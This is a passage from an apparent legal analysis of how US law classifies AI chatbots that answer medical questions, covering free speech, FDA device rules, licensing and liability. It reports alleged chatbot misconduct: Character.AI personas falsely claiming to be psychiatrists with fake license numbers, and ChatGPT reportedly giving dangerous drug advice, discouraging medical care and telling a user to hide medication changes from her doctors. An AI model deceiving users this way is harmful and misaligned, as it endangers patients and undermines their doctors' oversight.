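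Its conclusion about boards is less certain than its conclusion about lawsuits. The majority approved of malpractice law because a patient must prove injury and causation. A board doesn't award damages and doesn't have to prove either, yet it can impose the same penalties that Colorado threatened. A board could more easily defend disciplining a doctor for failing to ask about other medicines than for believing in an unusual treatment.

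### How litigants have used Chiles

Lawyers began citing *Chiles* within days. Jaffe (2026), in *The Supreme Court Denied Cert in Kory v. Bonta*, describes a challenge to California's power to discipline doctors for what they tell patients. A district judge had treated such speech as professional conduct and refused to block enforcement, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but Jaffe, who represents the plaintiffs, plans to ask the district court again. He reads *Chiles* as fully protecting any speech that is itself a treatment. Some broad language in the opinion supports him, but the Colorado law in *Chiles* discriminated by viewpoint, and a court could limit the decision to such laws.

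The Center for Individual Rights's *CIR Statement on Chiles v. Salazar* makes a similar argument against a Louisiana law that restricts the language some licensed practitioners may use. Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin (2026), in *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*, found that litigants have also cited *Chiles* outside health care, against laws on pricing algorithms, AI systems and what public employers may say about unions. No court had ruled on the *Chiles* argument in any of those three challenges by mid-July.

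Commentators disagree about how much will change. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision "dramatically shrinks" the authority of professions to set norms for advice. The Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* criticizes the Court for overlooking the many ways governments regulate professional speech to protect patients. These warnings are plausible for rules that prohibit a particular recommendation, but less convincing for license requirements, which the majority described as a traditional way to ensure that professionals are qualified.

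### Advisers without a license

Colorado's lawyer conceded at oral argument that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. The Court cited this as evidence that the advice was not tied to any unlawful act. Because the law restricted only licensed counselors, a similar law would not apply to a general model either.

Laws against practicing medicine without a license, by contrast, restrict people who lack training, and some have long covered speech. Jackson's dissent cites a 1911 case in which Colorado's licensing law defined the practice of medicine to include suggesting or recommending a treatment. A life coach who is free to discuss sexuality could still break such a law by telling a client which drug to take.

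Appeals courts disagree about whether laws that require a license to give individual advice regulate speech. Heather Kokesch Del Castillo ran a health-coaching business in California, which didn't require a license for it, and continued after she moved to Florida in 2015. She gave clients individual advice on diet and exercise and never claimed to be a health care professional. After a licensed dietitian complained, a state investigator posed as a client. Florida then ordered her to stop and charged her $754 in fines and fees.

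The Eleventh Circuit rejected Del Castillo's appeal in *Heather Kokesch Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022). It held that assessing a client's needs and developing a nutrition plan are professional conduct, and that the license requirement burdened her speech only incidentally. The judges considered themselves bound by an earlier decision about interior designers, which they thought *NIFLA* had not overturned.

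The Fifth Circuit took a different view in *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), which concerned a Texas rule against veterinarians giving medical advice by phone or online. It held that the rule regulated speech, because the state had penalized the veterinarian only for telling a bird's owner what he thought, not for reading charts or thinking about a case. This reasoning is more persuasive than the Eleventh Circuit's, and *Chiles* supports it. Florida, too, had fined Del Castillo for "providing individualized dietary advice", not for working out what to say.

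But an adviser can lose a First Amendment case even when the court treats the advice as speech. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help New Yorkers answer debt-collection lawsuits. The state provides a one-page form with boxes to check, yet in 70% to 90% of these cases the defendant never responds and loses by default. The volunteers would have charged nothing and followed a guide reviewed by outside experts, but New York law forbids anyone without a law license from giving advice about a particular person's case.

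In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit agreed that New York was regulating speech but held that the rule was content neutral. The rule applied to all individual legal advice, whether the adviser helped debtors or creditors, and left everyone free to discuss the law in public. The court therefore called for intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back to the lower court.

In March 2026, a few weeks before *Chiles*, Judge Lewis Kaplan upheld the rule under that test. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he noted that Upsolve could post its entire training guide online, including its advice on when to check each box. The rule barred it from applying that advice to a specific person's case, where people are most likely to rely on bad advice and be harmed by it. He declined to consider whether Upsolve's own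 volunteers would be reliable, because the question was whether licensing protected the public in general from unqualified advisers.

Upsolve has appealed, and its lawyers at the Institute for Justice object that, under Kaplan's ruling, no evidence could ever show that such a law restricts too much speech. In *Upsolve v. James*, a summary of the Manhattan Institute's brief supporting the nonprofit, Shapiro argues that New York should have to produce evidence on whether the advice harms anyone. This demand is reasonable when the advice is free, narrow and based on a reviewed guide, and when most defendants would otherwise get no help. The Seventh Circuit has been stricter with states, finding in *Richwine v. Matuszak* (2025) that a licensing law failed even intermediate scrutiny. *Chiles* could help either side in *Upsolve* because it treats spoken advice as speech but also describes licensing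 as a traditional way to check qualifications.

Kaplan's distinction between a guide and individual advice would be hard to apply to a model, because a single conversation can move from one to the other as the user adds details. If a user asks what doctors prescribe for insomnia, and the model replies that many use low doses of trazodone, the answer is much like a page in a guide. If the user then says he is 70 and takes medicine for high blood pressure, and the model suggests a dose for him, the answer is much more like the advice New York forbids. On Kaplan's reasoning, a developer could not escape a valid license requirement just by proving that its model was accurate.

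### Is a model's answer speech?

The best-known ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that his conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character had caused his death. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

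In May 2025 Conway accepted the company's argument that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as courts have let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its customers. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and people on social media, whose speech courts have protected. Conway thought it had not explained why those comparisons held for words strung together by a language model.

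Her ruling let the lawsuit continue, but the parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* emphasizes the ruling's qualifier "at this stage". Conway declined to hold that the output was speech, but she did not rule that it wasn't. Other critics think she should have gone further. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark".

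The mother's lawyers argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human's intent to communicate. As the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case* recounts, they relied partly on a 1983 decision about Blackie, a cat whose owners exhibited him as a talking animal. The court doubted that a cat had free-speech rights and joked that his owners could not assert them for him anyway, because Blackie could "speak for himself". The company called the comparison misplaced. The case is a weak precedent for denying First Amendment protection to chatbot output, since the people who build or use a model have speech rights even if the model has none.

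### Whose speech would it be?

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, argues that the speech rights of a program's creators may protect its output. This argument is strongest for choices the developer actually makes. If a company trains its model to mention the approval status of every drug it discusses, that policy expresses the company's judgment about how to inform people. It is less clear that the company is expressing anything when the model tells one user that trazodone may help him, because no employee wrote or read that sentence.

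Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. She asked whether a company makes an expressive choice of its own when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. A developer that claims medical answers as its own speech may also find it harder to deny responsibility when one of them injures someone.

Volokh and his coauthors put more weight on users' rights to receive information and to use a model in forming their own speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without asking whether the foreign senders had any First Amendment rights. A patient who wants to know about trazodone has the same interest in the answer whether it comes from a book or a model. Jackson would reply that patients can't sort through medical opinions for themselves and benefit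 only from information within the standard of care. But she was writing about patients in treatment, and her argument would be too broad if it let a state remove medical textbooks from libraries.

The third possibility is that a model's answer is nobody's speech. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a general model differs from a video game because its developer did not design it to convey any particular message. The model can produce countless statements that neither the developer nor the user has thought of or endorsed. Because people use output to learn and to prepare their own speech, Salib would still give it some protection, but less than speech receives.

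The argument from users' rights is the strongest of the three for medical questions. It fits the reason for protecting drug information, which is that people use it to make decisions, and it doesn't require a court to pretend that a company meant every sentence its model produced. Denying all protection would also let a state order every model to praise a drug that its officials favored, or to conceal the evidence against it, and the state would need only a rational reason for doing so.

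Pending cases may give courts another chance to decide. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is challenging a New York law that restricts such tools. Graves and colleagues report that the company cites *Chiles* to argue that laws regulating "advice" are content-based. New York answers that its law targets illegal price-fixing, so any speech involved is integrally related to unlawful conduct. A state could not make that argument about advice on an unapproved use that doctors may lawfully prescribe.

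xAI, which develops the Grok models, made a claim based on the developer's own speech. It sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law would force it to change editorial decisions made in building its model. In May the state repealed the provisions at issue, which left the future of the case uncertain.

Even a ruling that a model's output is fully protected speech would limit only what governments can do. Developers and deployers are private companies, so the First Amendment does not stop them from holding a model to stricter norms than the law could impose. The ruling also would not block every claim by an injured user, since speakers can still be liable for fraud and, in some circumstances, for negligence.

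## How does current law classify an AI that answers medical questions?

US law has no category made for a general AI model that answers medical questions. Officials, scholars and injured users have tried to classify such models under existing law as medical devices, unlicensed practitioners or defective products. These categories overlap, so a company that avoids one may still be covered by another. Utah, by contrast, has allowed one company's AI system to renew prescriptions.

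### Medical device

The FDCA defines both drugs and devices by their intended purpose. A product is a device if it is intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions, and does not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism. Software can qualify, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis of the legal position of chatbots.

The FDA judges this purpose by the same kinds of evidence it uses for drugs, under a parallel regulation, 21 CFR 801.4. Cooley cites a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves in which a federal court held that a manufacturer could not escape device status merely by disclaiming any intent to sell a device.

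This test is awkward to apply to a general model, which people also use to write emails and code. In Judge Livingston's example in *Caronia*, a hardware store that stocks turpentine becomes a drug seller only if it markets the turpentine for pain. Similarly, a developer that promotes its model for health questions gives the FDA much better evidence than one that merely knows people ask them. OpenAI could hardly call medical use incidental for ChatGPT Health, a dedicated service it released in January 2026 (Hansen, *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*).

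Congress removed some software from the device definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One exemption covers software that helps clinicians make decisions. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the FDA's current guidance, lists four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or sensors, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
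2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

Suppose a doctor asks such software how to treat insomnia in a 70-year-old man who takes blood pressure medicine. The software suggests several options, including low-dose trazodone, and cites both the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's advice against the drug and the reviews in its favor. The doctor can read those sources and decide, so the software probably qualifies. The four conditions do not require the FDA to have approved the recommended use, and the agency accepts guidelines and peer-reviewed studies as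 medical information, as well as approved labeling. If the doctor also uploaded an electrocardiogram for the software to interpret, the software would fail the first condition.

Software that offers only one recommendation falls outside the exemption. But under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. The FDA would still oversee software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, presumably because a doctor would have little time to check the prediction.

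If the 70-year-old asks the same question himself, the exemption does not apply, because it covers only support for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's other digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. CITI Program, a training organization, describes decision support for these users as "generally device territory".

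An answer to a patient is a device function only if the software meets the basic definition of a device. Under the FDA's policy on mobile medical apps, electronic medical textbooks fall outside that definition. Under the same policy, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against apps that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. A general model's overview of insomnia drugs resembles a textbook, unlike a recommendation that a particular patient start trazodone at 50 mg.

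The FDA's guidance on what manufacturers may send to clinicians is based on a similar assumption, that clinicians, unlike most patients, can check a claim. But a manufacturer can choose to write only to doctors, whereas the developer of a general model often doesn't know who is asking.

Another exemption covers general wellness software. On January 6, 2026, the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products, taking what Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026* calls a "pro-innovation" approach. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises companies that rely on this policy to avoid features that could imply diagnosis or medical management. A chatbot could suggest a regular bedtime under the policy, but not a prescription drug for insomnia.

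The FDA has done little about general chatbots. Its advisers discussed generative AI devices for mental health in late 2025, when an official said that none of the 1,200 AI-enabled devices the agency had authorized was for a mental health condition. *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) reports that the agency declined to say whether AI "doctor" chatbots fall under federal regulation. Christopher Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Payne that the FDA was giving companies "carte blanche". Cooley thinks the agency already has enough authority and attributes the lack of enforcement to timing and limited resources.

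Device regulation could require testing before release and reports of injuries afterward, which ordinary liability law does not. But the FDA authorizes a device for stated uses, and a general model has no fixed list of uses. A developer could seek authorization more easily for a separate health product than for a model that will discuss any topic.

The practice of medicine doctrine would probably not stop the FDA from regulating an AI that answers medical questions, because the doctrine protects practitioners from federal interference and a software company is not a practitioner. Robertson similarly argues that trying to practice medicine does not stop a product from being a device.

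### Unlicensed practitioner

State definitions of medical practice are broad. Pennsylvania's covers the "art and science" of curing disease and preserving health, which, read literally, could include a cookbook for people with diabetes. California's law covers anyone who diagnoses or prescribes for an ailment without a license. Cooley explains that Pennsylvania also forbids purporting to practice medicine or claiming, through a title or otherwise, to be authorized to practice it. A company could therefore break the law without giving anyone medical care.

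Pennsylvania relied on these rules in May 2026, when it sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. A state investigator searched for "psychiatry" and found "Emilie", a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, which had about 45,500 interactions by mid-April. The investigator told Emilie he felt sad and tired. According to the complaint, the chatbot suggested he might be depressed, offered an assessment, claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and gave a false Pennsylvania license number. The state asked the court to order the company to stop.

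The company replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer saying so. It also warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. Randi Seigel, a lawyer who spoke to Payne, considers the case novel because a user had created the character, which raises the question of how closely a developer must police its users. That argument is reasonable for the character's name and description but weaker for the license number, which the complaint says the chatbot supplied in conversation. A disclaimer is also less convincing when a user asks directly about credentials and gets a false answer. There is no known ruling in the case.

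Reporters at Spotlight PA, a news organization, tested characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. Characters on all five services gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026). In some cases, the reporter had to write the description that produced the doctor character.

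Other states have passed laws against this kind of impersonation. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers and deployers to use terms implying that a model's advice comes from a licensed health professional. It covers advertising and the model's output, and the state's licensing boards can enforce it. Delaware bars any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse". Cooley notes that the law also prohibits such an entity from obtaining a medical license or practicing medicine.

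Some states restrict the service itself as well as the title. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, alleging in part that its chatbots gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* calls this the first enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider.

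A general model that discusses trazodone and says it is not a doctor does not break a rule against impersonation, but it could still break a rule against unlicensed practice if it assesses a user's symptoms and recommends a treatment. Cooley advises companies to keep educational information separate from such advice and to enforce that separation within the model, since a disclaimer may only show that the company knew the law. A ban on falsely claiming to be licensed is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a restriction on honest advice, because *Chiles* and the cases on unlicensed advisers leave it unclear how far a state may restrict advice.

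### Product or service that causes injury

Injured users and their families have sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. Courts have not yet tested their allegations at trial.

Sam Nelson, who was 19, died in May 2025 after combining alcohol, Xanax and kratom, an herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by the kratom, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). The FDA has approved Xanax for anxiety and panic disorder, not nausea, and its labeling carries a prominent warning about combining it with opioids. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT failed to account for a danger that is described in the labeling and that a competent doctor would have pointed out.

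The parents sued in May 2026, bringing product liability claims and a claim under California's law on AI that appears to be medically licensed. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The company also said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that OpenAI had continued to improve its responses in sensitive situations.

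Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on July 22, 2026. He had asked ChatGPT about dizziness and changes in his blood pressure. Hansen reports that Winters alleges ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and said he would need to have eight to ten episodes before the matter became urgent. He then had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The complaint says that one of his doctors blamed the embolism on his immobility, and that in one of his first conversations ChatGPT advised him to see a doctor but never did so again.

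Winters makes eight claims, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws, according to *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is "not a doctor" and that no one should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). The company also says the model had safeguards to identify possible medical crises and encourage people to get professional help.

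In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death that February. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and was "effectively practicing medicine without a license", according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The complaint says she went from 400 mg of lamotrigine a day to none. It also alleges that the chatbot advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. As of October 28, no court had tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

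Another lawsuit alleges that OpenAI violated California law when ChatGPT advised a man on treatment for his mental health struggles (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

These plaintiffs have good reason to call ChatGPT a defective product, because under strict product liability they must show that a defect caused their injury but need not show that the company was careless. But courts have traditionally treated information differently from the object that carries it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in the book and that its publisher had no duty to check them.

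OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's answer is like a page in that encyclopedia. The plaintiffs can answer that they object to how the company built the product, for example its tendency to agree with users or to stop suggesting a doctor as a conversation goes on. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway accepted a version of this distinction and let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the Character.AI app, not the ideas its characters expressed. The distinction is hard to apply to medical advice. If a model wrongly recommends Xanax for nausea, the error is in what it says, but poor training or testing may have caused it.

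A negligence claim does not depend on whether the AI is a product, but the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care. Winters argues that OpenAI took on such a duty when ChatGPT began to guide him. If a court agrees, it must still decide what a careful company would have done. A jury could compare the model with a reasonable doctor, who would have asked more questions or examined Winters, or with a careful publisher, who would have done neither.

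Proving unlicensed practice may not help an injured person much. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue over violations of other statutes, but they can win only an injunction or the return of money, not compensation for an injury. States also differ on whether the lack of a license is evidence of negligence. *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) involved an unlicensed chiropractor whose patient became paralyzed, and New York's highest court held that the lack of a license was not evidence of negligence. The state's legislature later reversed that rule.

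### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for content that someone else provides. If a member of an internet forum recommends trazodone for sleep, the forum is generally not liable, though the member may be. The protection does not cover content that the service itself is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing.

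When a model quotes or links to a web page, its developer can argue with some force that the model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. That argument is much weaker when the model composes a new answer, because the developer trained the system that chose the words. Justice Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that Section 230 would not protect such content. His remark was not a ruling, and no appeals court appears to have settled the question.

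Claims about a product's design may avoid Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously before a fatal crash. Section 230 did not bar the claim because it concerned Snap's own design rather than another user's post. Section 230 also has no effect on federal criminal law, so it would not block a prosecution under the FDCA.

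Character Technologies has a better Section 230 argument than most developers because its users write the characters. But it would still have to explain who other than its own system produced Emilie's license number. A developer that defends an answer as its own protected speech under the First Amendment would also find it hard to attribute that answer to someone else under Section 230.

### Authorized prescriber

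Utah has given one AI system a legal role in prescribing. The legislature allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend some state rules temporarily so that companies can run supervised trials. In January 2026 the office began a pilot with Doctronic, whose chatbot evaluates patients and renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure and diabetes. The office argued that patients are often harmed when they don't take their medicine as prescribed, and that renewals make up about 80% of medication activity.

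In April, the state's medical licensing board asked the office to stop the pilot immediately. In a letter that Payne quotes, the board said that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and check for side effects and new drug interactions. It also complained that no one had consulted it. The office refused, saying it had sought doctors' advice and that a doctor would oversee renewals during the first phase.

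The board has a point about patients whose health has changed. A man who has taken trazodone safely for years may have started a blood pressure medicine since his last visit. But doctors also renew prescriptions without an examination, so a fair test would compare the chatbot's renewals with theirs.

Utah can waive only its own laws. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Payne that the arrangement has "no bearing" on federal law, including FDA regulation. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, thinks the Doctronic pilot highly likely did not comply with the FDCA. Federal law also allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them, and it is uncertain whether a state waiver gives software that status. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let an AI qualify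 as a practitioner if both a state and the FDA had authorized it, which suggests its sponsor saw a gap in current law.

Utah's permission covers one company's product and the renewal of certain prescriptions. It does not extend to a general model that someone asks about trazodone.

### Which category fits an answer about an unapproved use?

The classification depends more on how the model applies the information to the user than on whether the FDA has approved the drug for that use. If a user asks only what doctors prescribe for insomnia, a general answer about trazodone doesn't fit any of the categories well. It resembles a reference book, which anyone can publish without a license or FDA authorization.

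If the user then gives his age, symptoms and medicines, and the model recommends a particular dose of trazodone, the model is doing what state laws describe as medical practice. The FDA could also treat that function as a device if the developer's design or marketing showed that it intended the model to be used for treatment. Both classifications would be just as plausible if the model recommended a drug approved for insomnia. Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that claimed to be a doctor, and the FDA has left general models alone, so the developer's most immediate legal risk is a lawsuit if the user faints and breaks his hip.

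Drug misbranding law fits poorly in either case, because the developer does not distribute trazodone and its model's answer does not show what the manufacturer intends the drug for. But if the manufacturer pays for the answer or deploys the model itself, the output could count as the manufacturer's own speech. The FDA's guidance on decision support software expressly leaves open which labeling rules apply to software that a drug company distributes.

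Injury lawsuits come closest to covering every kind of medical answer, but they help only people who have already been hurt and can show what caused the injury. A man who took trazodone on a model's advice, slept no better, and put off seeing a doctor about his sleep apnea would find it hard to win such a lawsuit.

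## Which role do the developer, the deployer and the user each play?

The same general model can represent a drug manufacturer in one product and assist a clinician in another. Its role depends on who deploys it, who pays for it and who controls its answers. A developer that sells no drugs and has no backing from a manufacturer appears to fall outside the FDA's rules on promotion, but those rules can apply once a manufacturer influences the model's answers.

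### When a manufacturer answers for someone else's words

The FDA's definition of a "firm" includes anyone communicating on a manufacturer's behalf, but it doesn't specify how involved a manufacturer must be before an outsider's words count as its own. The agency's draft guidance *Fulfilling Regulatory Requirements for Postmarketing Submissions of Interactive Promotional Media* (2014) gives more detail in explaining which online promotional material companies must submit to the agency. The draft isn't binding and predates today's chatbots, but its test for involvement is broad enough to apply to them.

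Under the draft, a company is responsible for promotion on any site that it owns, controls, creates, influences or operates, even if its influence is limited. A company that may review an outside website's content before publication is responsible for that content, and a company that pays a blogger to promote its drug is responsible for the blog. But a company that only provides funding, for example through an unrestricted educational grant, is not responsible for the content. If a company supplies an advertisement to an independent site and has no influence over where it appears, it is responsible only for the advertisement. If it suggests where to place the advertisement, it must also submit the surrounding pages so that the FDA can see the context.

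By this test, a trazodone manufacturer could give an AI company an unconditional grant without becoming responsible for the model's answers. If the grant let the manufacturer review the model's instructions about insomnia, the FDA could attribute the resulting answers to the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer never requested a change. The test is fairly easy to apply, but it probably gives too little weight to money's influence, because an AI company that hopes to renew a grant has a reason to please the manufacturer without being asked.

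The draft treats independent users differently. If a patient with no link to the company writes on its forum that trazodone helped him sleep, the FDA will not ordinarily regard his comment as the company's promotion. The same should apply to what a patient types into the company's chatbot, but the chatbot's reply is the company's own speech.

### One model in five products

The table shows how these rules apply to five products built on the same model. The last column gives the closest familiar role, whose norms might apply by analogy where the law has no rule.

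| Product | Who speaks | Who profits | Who is responsible for the drug's labeling | Norms that apply by law | Closest familiar role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer's chatbot about its own drug** | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, from sales | The manufacturer | FDA rules on labeling and promotion | Sales representative |
| **Chatbot of a telehealth company that sells the drug** | The company and its clinicians | The company, from sales and consultations | The manufacturer, and possibly the company if it sells the drug for a new use | Standard of care, rules on deceptive advertising, and possibly FDA rules on intended use | Sales representative before the consultation, clinician during it |
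| **Hospital tool for clinicians** | The hospital and its software supplier | The supplier, from fees; the hospital may save on drug costs | The manufacturer | Standard of care and device law | Reference work |
| **General assistant with no drug to sell** | The developer | The developer, from subscriptions | The manufacturer | Liability, licensing and consumer law | Reference work for general questions, clinician for personal ones |
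| **Assistant funded by drug advertising** | The developer in the answer, the manufacturer in the advertisement | Both | The manufacturer | FDA rules for the advertisement, and for any answer the manufacturer influences | Medical journal that carries advertisements |

The manufacturer's chatbot is the clearest case. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), which the 2014 draft cites, the Supreme Court held that written material that supplements or explains a drug can be labeling even if it isn't attached to the drug. The FDA applied the same idea to software in its 2023 draft guidance, which covered software distributed "by or on behalf of a drug sponsor" whose output relates to the sponsor's drug, as the FDA explained in the Federal Register. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance Outlining Its Regulatory Approach to Prescription Drug Use* (2023), anything such software presented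 to a patient, carer or clinician, including sounds, would count as prescription drug labeling.

Under the final version, which the FDA announced in October 2026, a drug's prescribing information should generally describe an app that connects to a medical device, such as an asthma inhaler. It should describe a standalone app, such as a symptom tracker, only if the company shows that the app is essential for safe and effective use or has a meaningful clinical benefit. In most cases, the FDA will treat what a companion app displays as promotional material. A manufacturer that offers a trazodone chatbot should therefore expect the agency to treat the chatbot's answers much like advertising.

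This creates a practical problem, because companies must send promotional material to the FDA when they first use it, and a chatbot that composes a new answer for each user has no final text to send. The 2014 draft allows some flexibility for real-time media such as live podcasts, but the FDA wrote it for material that people produce. Speakers at a March 2026 conference said companies had to develop their own practices for using AI in drug promotion because the FDA had issued no guidance on it (Eglovitch, 2026, *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion*). A cautious manufacturer might let its chatbot choose only among answers its staff have already reviewed.

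The manufacturer could also face a fraud investigation if a chatbot steers patients toward unapproved uses and Medicare or another federal program pays, according to the podcast DarshanTalks. Such a case would extend the theory behind the Neurontin settlement, but the government would still have to link the chatbot's answers to particular prescriptions.

The AI developer's role in this arrangement is less certain. If it writes the chatbot's instructions to suit the manufacturer's campaign, it is arguably part of the "firm" because it is communicating on the manufacturer's behalf. If it only rents out its model, it is more like the company that prints a brochure.

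A telehealth company combines medical care with selling. Under 21 CFR 201.128, the FDA's regulation on intended use, a seller who intends a drug for a use other than the manufacturer's must supply adequate labeling for that use. If a telehealth chatbot tells visitors that trazodone will help them sleep, and the company then sells it to them, the chatbot's answer is evidence that the company intends the drug for sleep. But the FDA's definition of a "firm" does not mention clinics or pharmacies. A company that only arranges consultations and sends prescriptions to a separate pharmacy could argue that it does not meet the definition.

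In September 2025 the FDA sent warning letters to telehealth companies about their claims for compounded weight-loss drugs. The agency had never approved those products, so the letters do not settle how it would treat claims about an approved drug like trazodone. The practice of medicine doctrine would protect the company's doctor, who may recommend trazodone after assessing a patient. The doctrine is a much weaker defense for a chatbot that recommends the drug before any clinician is involved, especially if the company earns nothing when a visitor decides against treatment.

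A hospital tool gives its answers to clinicians, who decide how to use them. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's leniency toward software that offers clinicians a single recommendation can extend to a tool that names one approved drug. The hospital has no drug of its own to promote, but it may instruct the model to prefer drugs on its formulary, the list of medicines it stocks. Because hospitals choose those medicines partly on price, a clinician should be able to see when the formulary has affected a recommendation.

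The developer of a general assistant fits the FDA's description of an "independent third party", someone who is not acting on a company's behalf when discussing its product. The definition comes from *Addressing Misinformation About Medical Devices and Prescription Drugs* (2024), an FDA draft on how companies may respond to false claims online. Under the draft, a company may correct an outsider's false statement that suggests an unapproved use. If the company follows the FDA's recommendations, the agency does not intend to treat the correction by itself as evidence of a new intended use.

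If a general model wrongly told users that trazodone cannot affect blood pressure, the drug's manufacturer could publish a correction, assuming the FDA treats a model's answers like other online information. But the manufacturer might never learn of the error, because the model's answers are private and vary from user to user. The developer is better placed to find and fix such mistakes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

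Developers also set conditions for the businesses that use their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid anyone to build or offer an AI tool that gives other people tailored advice requiring a license, unless there is "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials, or automate high-stakes medical actions without human review. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners if it is satisfied with their safeguards.

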